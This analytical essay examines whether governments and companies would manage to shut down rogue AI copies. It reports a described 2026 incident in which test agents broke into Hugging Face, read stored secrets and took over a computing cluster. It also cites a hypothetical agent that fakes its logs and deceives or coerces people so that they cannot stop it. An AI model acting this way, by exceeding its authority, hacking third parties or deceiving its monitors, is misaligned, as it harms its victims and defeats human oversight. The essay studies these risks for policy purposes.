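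Suppose copies are running at 20 hosting companies. (The figures here and in the two worked examples below are illustrative.) A company loses $5 million by switching off its affected machines. The copies at any one company do $1 million of damage to each of the 20, including the company itself. Switching them off saves the group $20 million, but the company that does so avoids only $1 million of damage itself. Each company therefore does better by leaving its machines on, whatever the others do. If all 20 leave them on, each suffers $20 million of damage, which they could have avoided by losing $5 million each.

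The problem is slightly different under the third premise, where copies can spread again from any company that stays online. Nineteen shutdowns then achieve nothing lasting until the twentieth company joins in. A company gains $15 million if all 20 act, but loses $5 million if it acts and any other company doesn't. Acting therefore makes sense only if the chance that all 19 others will act is above 25 percent, which requires each of them to be about 93 percent likely to act. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each company is willing to act once it is sure the others will.

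Each company wants the others to act against rogue AI copies first, either because it hopes to benefit without paying or because it wants proof that its own money won't be wasted. Somebody has to pay or force a free rider to act, but a promise that the others can't easily break might be enough for a company that only doubts they will join in.

### How much depends on the last few parties

Suppose a recall needs all 20 parties to comply, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 36 percent (0.95 to the power of 20). For that chance to reach 90 percent, each party would need about a 99.5 percent chance of complying.

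If 1 percent of the copies survived a recall and their number then doubled every two weeks, they would regain their former number in about 13 weeks, after between six and seven doublings. A recall that left only 0.1 percent would delay their recovery by less than seven more weeks. At the pace Air and colleagues measured, recovery from 1 percent would take between three and seven hours, as long as the copies kept finding suitable machines.

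Both examples may make recall look harder than it is, because they assume that the parties decide independently. Parties rarely do, since they see the same evidence, answer to some of the same governments and watch one another. If each of the 20 parties were still 95 percent likely to comply, but all of them always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 95 percent. There would also be a 5 percent chance that nobody acted, which is almost impossible when the decisions are independent.

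A recall may also succeed despite a few holdouts. If it can work with two of the 20 parties missing, the chance of success in the independent case rises from 36 to 92 percent. Whether it can work depends on which two are missing, because a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The recall might succeed without two small hosts but could fail without Amazon.

The authorities might not need to remove every copy. Suppose 100 copies out of 10,000 survive and would double every two weeks if left alone. Removing about five a day would keep their number level, whereas holding the original 10,000 steady would take about 500 removals a day. Police and hosts might sustain that smaller effort for years if they could find new copies quickly and society could tolerate whatever 100 copies can do. But the survivors would probably be the copies that are best at hiding.

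The outcome then depends on how long the average copy runs before somebody removes it. If copies would otherwise double every two weeks and face a steady risk of removal, their number shrinks when the average copy lasts less than about 20 days, which is the doubling time divided by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two). The limit is about 35 hours for copies that double every day and under an hour and a half for copies that double every hour.

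### How quickly illegal websites come down

*Phishing* websites imitate a bank or shop to trick people into giving away their passwords. A bank that wants one removed often has to persuade a stranger in another country to delete it, usually without help from police or courts. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long phishing sites and other illegal sites stayed online. The phishing figures below cover sites that imitated one large online company in January 2008 and that the company knew about. A median of zero means most sites were gone before the researchers first checked them.

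| Type of site | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, on free web hosting | The imitated company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing, on hacked machines | The imitated company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Mostly volunteers | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
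| Illegal pharmacies | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

Moore and Clayton concluded that how long a site stayed up depended more on the motivation of whoever wanted it removed than on the law or the criminals' technical tricks. Some phishing sites and online pharmacies used "fast-flux" hosting, which keeps moving a site among many hijacked machines. These phishing sites lasted 96 hours on average, while the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long.

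Companies sometimes leave a shared problem to others, as banks did with the websites that phishing gangs used to hire people who would pass on stolen money. Each site harmed many banks at once, so no bank could be sure whether removing one would help itself or a competitor. In October 2007 one gang imitated a real firm, Draper Investment Company, under seven web addresses. All seven went offline together within 62 hours, apparently because the firm took action. The gang then reused the design under an invented company name, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

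The sites with child sexual abuse images stayed online for a month on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation reported foreign sites to the authorities or a hotline in the country concerned. It told the researchers that contacting foreign hosts itself would be "treading on other people's toes". By contrast, banks and the firms they hired wrote directly to whoever ran the machine, in any country. Many hosts would respond to an email, so an official trying to recall AI copies could lose weeks by sending every request through national police.

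If rogue copies were removed as quickly as the phishing, escrow or recruitment sites, a population that doubled every two weeks would shrink. It would not shrink if they were removed only as quickly as the abuse images or pharmacies, and none of these rates could control copies that doubled every hour. Hosts also have less reason to delete a rogue copy than a phishing page, which is worthless to them, because the copy may be a paying customer. Criminals also hacked about 22 percent of the machines again within 24 weeks, often because the owners had not fixed the original weakness.

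### When firms keep their lists to themselves

The online company in Moore and Clayton's study did not know about every site that imitated it. The 155 sites on free hosting that it missed lasted 115 hours on average, compared with 4.3 hours for those it knew about. Somebody else had usually found the sites it missed but had not told the company.

Banks hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed, and in 2008 these firms did not share their lists of sites. Moore and Clayton obtained the lists of two large firms, each with about 50 to 100 banks as clients, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. More than a third of the pages imitating those banks were unknown to the firm hired to remove them.

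CircleID (2008) reported on the researchers' second paper, which measured the effect of this secrecy. A site lasted about five days longer if the responsible firm never learned of it, and two days longer if the firm learned late. Clayton's Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, estimated the extra money at risk at $326 million a year, using a model he called "rough and ready".

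One firm stood to gain much more than the other from sharing. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”*, estimated that sharing would have cut the sums at risk over six months from $276 million to $113 million for one firm's banks, but only from $32 million to $28.5 million for the other's. The second firm would have given a competitor valuable information and received little in return.

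Eric Olson, a vice president at the removal firm Cyveillance, objected that compulsory sharing would drive the best firms out of the business, because weaker competitors would get the results of their investment for free. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore accepted that free riding was a concern but doubted that it would drive the best firms out. He proposed a club in which a neutral body would pool the lists, and firms that gained more than they gave would pay a finder's fee. Someone from another firm, PhishLabs, pointed out that internet providers often supplied data under contracts that forbade passing it on.

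Security companies searching for rogue AI copies could face the same conflict, since a list of infected addresses would be worth money to them. A finder's fee might resolve the conflict, but only if the companies had agreed on one before the emergency.

### The Conficker worm

In late 2008 a worm called Conficker began spreading between Windows computers. Each day the infected machines generated a new list of web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could take control by registering any one of those addresses, so defenders had to block them all. This makes Conficker a good test of whether many organizations can act together when a single gap could defeat their effort.

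At first, researchers and antivirus companies registered hundreds of the addresses separately to count infected machines, and shared their findings only in private, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*. They had seen the risk of working separately weeks earlier, when the security company FireEye was registering the backup addresses of another botnet, Srizbi, at its own expense. FireEye stopped because of the cost, and the criminals then registered some of the addresses themselves and regained control of the infected machines.

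Early versions of Conficker generated 250 addresses a day under eight top-level domains (endings such as .com or .org). To block them, Microsoft, antivirus companies and academics worked with domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. This informal alliance became the Conficker Working Group (2010).

The author responded with a version that generated more than 50,000 addresses a day. SecurityWeek reported that these covered 103 national domains, such as .fr and .in. Most of their registries had no formal relationship with ICANN, and local laws sometimes hindered blocking. The group had to work with organizations in more than 100 countries, according to Network Computing's *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*.

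If each of the 103 registries had independently had a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would have been about half a percent. Yet the group considers its greatest success to be keeping the author from gaining control of the infected machines. Either the registries were much more reliable than 95 percent, or the author did not exploit the gaps they left. The group's claim also needs qualifying, because the later version could pass updates directly between machines, and some machines received new software that way in April 2009.

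Most of the addresses were meaningless strings of letters that nobody else wanted, so the registries lost little by blocking them, and hardly anyone was harmed. A hosting company asked to switch off its AI machines would lose much more.

The Conficker Working Group failed to clean the infected computers, which by some estimates numbered up to 15 million at the peak, and called this its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Some members thought a complete cleanup might never have been realistic, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*, and the registries had to keep blocking addresses to stop the worm from returning. A later count in Senki's *Conficker Working Group* found infected machines in more than 12,000 separate networks every day.

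The organizations had contained the worm but not eradicated it. About a hundred registries could cut off its instructions, but cleaning the machines would have required action from millions of owners, many of whom probably didn't know their machines were infected. The later campaign against the PlugX worm had similar trouble, even though responders could delete that worm remotely. For AI copies, the number of owners would depend on the size of the model. A large model needs so many chips that responders might have to deal with only a few dozen companies.

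### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two companies didn't discover that they were investigating the same incident until a week after the intrusion ended.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without authorization. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 after another alert, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests two days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling that incident did not know the significance of the agents' messages.

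The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a freely available model on its own machines. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covered about 17,600 actions in less than five days.

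On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate what the agents had been doing. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It told the public the next day.

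Each company had held part of the evidence, much as the phishing firms had, but did not know there was anything to compare. Neither seems to have hidden its part from the other. Hugging Face could not name the model in its public notice, and OpenAI had not yet connected its own warnings to an attack on somebody else.

Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two teams connected, according to OpenAI (2026), so the delay in connecting probably did Hugging Face little further harm. A shorter delay inside OpenAI was more damaging. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

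OpenAI then needed several days to shut down its own models. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29, they shut down another version they had since identified. All these models were running legally on machines OpenAI controlled. Finding every copy would be much harder if they were spread among companies that didn't know about them.

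### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses AI systems to monitor the reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

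Under the 30-minute rule, staff who are unsure need a good reason to let a test continue. In June, the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The rule may not have stopped the test on June 27, however, because the responders knew what was causing the alert and still thought it acceptable.

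Even if everyone follows the rule, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, long enough for one or two rounds of copying at the pace Air and colleagues measured. The rule also applies only inside OpenAI. The company is clarifying who decides when to notify affected outsiders, but it has not announced a similar time limit for telling them.

After the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face also sped up its response. It now pages someone within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week.

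### Negligence or a rogue AI

Some critics dispute that the July incident involved an AI going rogue. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay it was an example of negligence. Other skeptics noted that people at OpenAI had chosen to disable some safeguards for the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

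The missed warnings support the charge of negligence, and OpenAI itself says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. But the delay between the two companies would have been the same whatever the agents' motives. If anything, negligence makes the case more relevant to a recall, because a careless company has more reason to be embarrassed about warning others.

### Reasons to delay and reasons to hurry

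Stopping work costs a firm money, and cutting off a customer can too. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release, which it says came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Moore and Clayton observe that an internet provider has no incentive to annoy a major client by suspending its website over a doubtful complaint.

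A firm loses more by pausing if its competitors keep working. The anti-phishing firms kept useful information from one another for competitive reasons, even though sharing it would have protected their clients. It is unknown whether competition also influenced OpenAI's decisions in June and July.

A company that admits responsibility also exposes itself to legal action. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control and led to a criminal conviction. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent,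 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Legal risk can also make companies act faster. In the United States and the European Union, a host can lose its legal protection if it learns of certain illegal material and fails to remove it promptly. In a 2004 experiment that Moore and Clayton describe, researchers posted a text from 1871 with ten Dutch internet providers and then falsely complained that it broke copyright. Seven removed it, taking between three hours and three days. Similar liability for rogue AI copies would probably get hosts to act quickly, but people could also use false reports to shut down competitors.

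Concern for reputation could either discourage or encourage companies to disclose incidents. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced growing calls for more details three days after it admitted its role. That might teach other companies to say as little as possible. But Thickstun told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that OpenAI's investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful, which would help a company preparing to go public. Platformer notes that OpenAI eventually published much more than the law required. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Perhaps such admissions are easier once another company has gone first.

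A company's strongest reason to act quickly is its own losses. Phishing sites disappeared within hours when the company they imitated was losing money and customers' trust. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days because its own systems were under attack. OpenAI let its tests continue in June but stopped them on the day its agents took over part of its own infrastructure. A host running a rogue copy may have no such losses. If the copy pays its rent and attacks only third parties, the host has little reason to act quickly unless someone offers to cover its costs or threatens it with larger ones.

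## Why leaders might wait too long

Even a leader who could order a shutdown alone would have to decide whether it was worth the damage. The fourth premise of the argument for refusal is that leaders will judge the damage too great until it is too late.

A simple rule gives the point at which a shutdown is worth ordering. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss a catastrophe would cause, *e* the share of that loss the shutdown would avert, and *C* the collateral cost. Acting pays if

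*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the lowest value of *p* at which a leader should act. Suppose a shutdown would cost $50 billion, a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, and the shutdown would avert half of that loss. (The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) The leader should then act once *p* exceeds 2 percent. If copies in havens survive and the shutdown averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

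The obstacles to a recall therefore compound. Doubling the collateral cost to $100 billion would by itself raise the bar from 2 percent to 4, but together with the havens it raises the bar to 20 percent. Doubt about whether other countries will comply also raises the bar, because it lowers *e*. In the earlier example of 20 parties, the chance that all of them would comply was 36 percent. If the shutdown averts half the loss when they all comply and nothing when they don't, *e* averages 0.18 and the bar is about 5.6 percent at the original collateral cost. At that same cost, once *e* falls below 0.01, the shutdown costs more than it saves even if the catastrophe is certain.

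*L* is the hardest number to set, especially if the catastrophe might include human extinction. If *L* is $500 trillion, the probability threshold for a shutdown drops from the original 2 percent to 0.02 percent, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. A leader who took such a figure literally would order shutdowns on very weak evidence.

Real leaders may also count less of the loss than the rule requires, because the harm might fall on foreigners or come after they have left office. A leader who counted all of the collateral cost but only a fifth of the loss would wait until *p* reached 10 percent. The collateral cost can also look larger to a government. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he worries that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A president with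 that worry would count the lost lead as part of the collateral cost of switching off American data centers.

### Waiting for the damage to match the cost

Gruetzemacher proposes triggering containment when the damage from an incident roughly matches the damage containment would do. This agrees with the rule above if "damage" from the incident means the expected harm that a shutdown would still prevent. If the damage grew quickly, a government that counted only the harm already done would act much later than the rule recommends.

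Suppose rogue copies do $100 million of damage on the first day, and the daily damage doubles each day after that. The total passes $50 billion on the ninth day, when the copies do 256 times as much damage as on the first. On the tenth day, they would do as much damage as in the first nine days combined.

One advantage of a trigger based on past damage is that officials can measure the damage without agreeing on *p*. They could keep that advantage and act sooner by setting the trigger far below the cost of the shutdown. In this example, damage would pass a $50 million threshold on the first day, but many ordinary cyberattacks would pass it too.

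Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification before the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electric power over a wide area, and he concedes that this verification may not come quickly. The rule also requires a high *p* for such measures, above 80 percent if the shutdown itself would cost $2 trillion and the other figures stay the same.

### Why the danger may look small

Officials can't raise their estimate of *p* in response to an event nobody has noticed. *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted in the summer of 2026 that experimental models had reached the wider web without the companies knowing.

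Leaders can draw opposite conclusions even from an incident that everyone notices. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences of the Hugging Face attack were limited, but that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that people should take it as a "warning shot". A leader could just as easily conclude that AI models had escaped without causing much harm.

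A capable system might also deliberately keep *p* looking low. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that adapts a leading model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm falsified logs throughout, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

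Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why milder responses might fail, leaving cutting the power as the only option. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about any of these by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people involved. If all four happened together, they argue, it would be because a hostile system had tried to arrange it, not by chance.

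People can fail to agree even when no AI causes the disagreement. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers during large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. No one had decided beforehand when such attacks would count as a national crisis, so the players spent their time debating what they were facing.

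The players also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer's account. Their own government had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. The exercises were about criminals misusing a model, and a runaway model might frighten ministers more. But a government that had promoted the company responsible would have the same reason to hope the problem was small.

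### False alarms and blame

A leader who orders a shutdown whenever *p* just reaches 2 percent will do so 49 times out of 50 when no catastrophe was coming. The shutdowns would still be financially justified, since 50 of them at $50 billion each cost $2.5 trillion, half the cost of one $5 trillion catastrophe. But few politicians would stay in office long enough to see that benefit.

The problem remains even with good detection, because dangerous outbreaks are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 serious cyber incidents a year and ten of them involve rogue copies that are spreading. A test that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other incidents produces about 109 alarms, of which only about 8 percent are real. If one real outbreak in ten would become catastrophic, then *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is about 0.8 percent after an alarm, well below the threshold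 for acting.

A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, would change the answer. The chance that the outbreak was real would then be about 89 percent, and *p* would be almost 9 percent. A quick second check could therefore be very useful. But if an AI had forged the logs behind both tests, they would no longer be independent, and even together they would be useless.

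Officials also remember old warnings of cyber catastrophe. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that such predictions have followed the same failed script in the United States for thirty years: disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward. He was responding to a report in October that AI companies were rehearsing for a major attack, probably a cyberattack, that they expected within six to twelve months. He objects that the news media treat such scenarios, and the worry of serious people, as evidence of the threat.

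Thirty years of failed predictions give officials good reason to discount another one that rests only on a scenario. But a busy official may wrongly extend that doubt to records of an actual break-in, such as those OpenAI and Hugging Face had in July.

A leader who acts on a false alarm also risks being blamed for it. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The government stopped the program after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although preparation saved far more money. A successful shutdown would look even worse to voters than wasted preparation, because they would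 experience the outage but never see the catastrophe it prevented.

Voters may also blame somebody else if the government waits. After the incidents of 2026, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible when AI systems broke into other organizations' computers during testing. Fifty-six percent named the company that built and deployed the system, and only 8 percent named the government or regulators. A minister would be publicly responsible for a shutdown order. But people might be much harder on a government that had received a clear warning and done nothing while hospitals failed.

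### What a day's delay does

Waiting can be the right choice if better evidence will arrive soon. Suppose the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 5 percent and a one-day investigation would settle whether one is coming. Acting now gains $75 billion on average, which is 5 percent of the $2.5 trillion in losses averted, minus the $50 billion cost of the shutdown. Suppose the copies spread during that day, so that a shutdown would then cost $100 billion and avert only 40 percent of the total loss, or $2 trillion. Waiting still gains $95 billion on average, because the leader pays for a shutdown only in the one case in 20 that needs it.

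If the copies reach havens during that day and *e* falls to 0.1, waiting gains only $20 billion and the leader should act at once. The choice depends on how fast the copies spread compared with how fast investigators learn. If the investigation settles nothing, waiting another day can look as reasonable as it did the day before.

The table shows one possible outbreak, again assuming that the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The figure for a cloud region falls within the range estimated earlier for a three-day shutdown of Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and the other figures are assumptions.

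| Where the copies are | Collateral cost (*C*) | Share of loss averted (*e*) | Lowest *p* at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known server | $10,000 | 0.9 | About 2 in a billion |
| One data center | $100 million | 0.9 | 0.002% |
| One cloud region | $10 billion | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Regions in several countries | $50 billion | 0.5 | 2% |
| Many countries, including havens | $200 billion | 0.1 | 40% |
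| Nearly everywhere | $500 billion | 0.05 | Acting never pays |

Suppose a leader's estimate of *p* was 0.001 percent when the copies were in one data center, then 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 20 percent at the next three stages. Each estimate is below the threshold for its stage. The leader could apply the rule correctly every time and never order a shutdown, even though the estimate grew 20,000-fold.

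The top row of the table counts against the case for refusal. Switching off one known server is worthwhile on almost any suspicion, and a hosting company can do it without a president's approval. A leader faces the hard choice only if companies and investigators have missed easy chances to stop the copies, or if the copies were already widespread when somebody first noticed them.

### Fifty players and a rogue AI

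In a RAND exercise published in October 2025, participants faced a similar decision during a simulated global attack by rogue AI agents. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants acted as a National Security Council committee, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former principals (the most senior officials) and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between sessions. Officials filled all 11 places in the fourth but only one of the 12 in the third.

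In the first turn, the players learned of attacks on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible until the second turn, set a week later, when they learned that it was autonomous AI agents. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

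The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

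All four groups wanted to selectively shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and put critical infrastructure out of their reach. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, but had no estimates. They therefore lacked both *e* and *C* in the rule.

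In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI. The players' ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wished for a plan made before the crisis, backup systems for services such as food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing.

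The prospect of disruption does not seem to have deterred these players. Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They held back mostly because they lacked information and the means to act. On this evidence, a government might fail to shut the copies down because it did not know how, which would look the same from outside as a refusal.

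However, the exercise tested willingness to act only under conditions that favored action. People had already died before the first turn began, and in the second turn the organizers told the players that a rogue AI was responsible. A real leader would first face weeks when *p* looks low. The players also had no voters, donors or real hospitals to lose, and they only made recommendations.

Four sessions is also a very small sample. Even if only half of all such groups would want a shutdown, four in a row would want one about 6 percent of the time. The organizers made small changes to the scenario between sessions, and the published results are themes from notetakers' records, with no count of who favored what. RAND's wider program has included 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on it, but the other scenarios pose different problems. An exercise of this size can reveal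 obstacles that planners had not thought of, such as the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help, but it can't show how likely a real president would be to order a shutdown.

### September 2001 and the spring of 2020

Governments have ordered very large shutdowns before. On September 11, 2001, less than an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Sliney was on his first day as a manager at the US air traffic command center, and nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 planes landed safely. Commercial flights resumed two days later, and Congress soon set aside up to $5 billion to compensate airlines for the closure and the slump that followed.

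Everything in the rule favored grounding flights that morning. Three hijacked planes had already hit buildings, so the danger was obvious. A plane on the ground can't hit anything, so *e* was high for any attack still to come. The cost was modest, and one agency could reach nearly every pilot by radio. Even so, the order to land came too late for those three planes and did not stop the fourth, which crashed after its passengers fought the hijackers.

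Air traffic controllers ordering planes to land can locate them by radar and contact the pilots by radio. An official facing rogue AI copies would have no similar way to locate all the copies or contact everyone running them. Pilots also already plan to land, whereas a data center has no equivalent routine for shutting down, and its operator could not promise that everything would work again in two days.

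The lockdowns of 2020 are a closer match, because the threat kept doubling and leaders had to act on forecasts. Britain confirmed its first cases of Covid-19 on January 31 and told people to stay at home on March 23, 52 days later. By then, northern Italy's hospitals had filled up, other countries had locked down, and researchers at Imperial College London had projected about 510,000 British deaths if nobody did anything.

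Britain's public inquiry into Covid concluded in November 2025 that the government had acted too late. It cited modeling in which locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. The table shows the same pattern, in which delaying a shutdown makes it more damaging and less effective.

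Yet leaders did order lockdowns in 2020, accepting far more economic damage than in the illustrative example. US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.8 percent in April, and the world economy shrank by about 3 percent that year. Some of this would have happened without any orders, since many people were already staying at home. The public also didn't blame leaders mainly for the visible damage, at least at first, as more than nine in ten Britons supported the lockdown when it started.

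Democracies will sometimes accept huge losses to stop a spreading threat. Authoritarian governments will too, as Iran's did with its blackouts in 2026. But there is some evidence that leaders act late, since in both 2001 and 2020 they acted only after people had died in plain view.

The harm from delay depends on how fast the copies multiply. Over Britain's 52 days, copies that doubled every two weeks would have multiplied about 13-fold, which a government might still manage. If they doubled every day, 100 copies would pass a million in under two weeks, provided they kept finding suitable machines.

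Lockdowns also did some good even when many people broke the rules, because each contact avoided slowed the virus a little. Slowing the spread of AI copies would help in the same way, but a few copies left running in a haven could start the growth again. Much of the economy survived in 2020 by moving online, an option that a government would remove if it cut networks or closed cloud regions.

Colgan and colleagues suggest that officials might quickly override legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They worry more about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Both precedents are consistent with this distinction, since leaders could see the dangers on television. A leader would find it much harder to justify closing a data center because an AI was quietly stealing money from a few hundred organizations.

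### What voters say about an off switch

American voters strongly favor being able to turn AI systems off. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support was 88 percent among Democrats and 83 percent among Republicans. In a July poll, 80 percent of US adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

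The fear behind those answers is also widespread. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. In an Associated Press poll that Fortune reported in October, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also thought it highly important for AI policy to help the economy grow, and a leader considering a shutdown might have to choose between control and growth. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

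People can want an off-switch to exist without wanting anyone to use it. Survey respondents were asked only to agree or disagree with the off-switch question, which did not describe how the switch would work. They were not asked whether they would accept, for example, losing their bank's website for three days if it were used. Most of the survey's other policy questions made people choose between two options, each presented with the strongest objection to it.

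In the same survey, support for banning local data centers depended on the alternative. The ban was chosen by 57 percent of people when the alternative was allowing data centers with no rules for AI, but by only 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety requirements. Support for a real shutdown might fall by as much once people heard what else would be shut off along with the AI, or it might rise once they had seen what the AI could do, as support for lockdowns did in 2020.

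## Legal powers and plans made in advance

Leaders might refuse to order a shutdown simply because they are unprepared. Between them, the players in the RAND and European exercises lacked a plan, an estimate of the damage and an agreed definition of a crisis. Governments could prepare all of these before an incident. If leaders hold back for lack of preparation, a government that prepared would be much more likely to order a shutdown in time.

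### Who can order a shutdown today

The table lists six laws and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who would have to obey | Reach over copies on other people's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Companies that supply general-purpose AI models | None |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | In force | Owners of communications facilities | Might cut their connections |
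| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of leading models | None, since it only requires reports |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and some computing clusters | Only on some large clusters |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | AI companies with large revenues | Little or none |
| British last-resort power | Government opposes it | Data centers in Britain | Full, but only within Britain |

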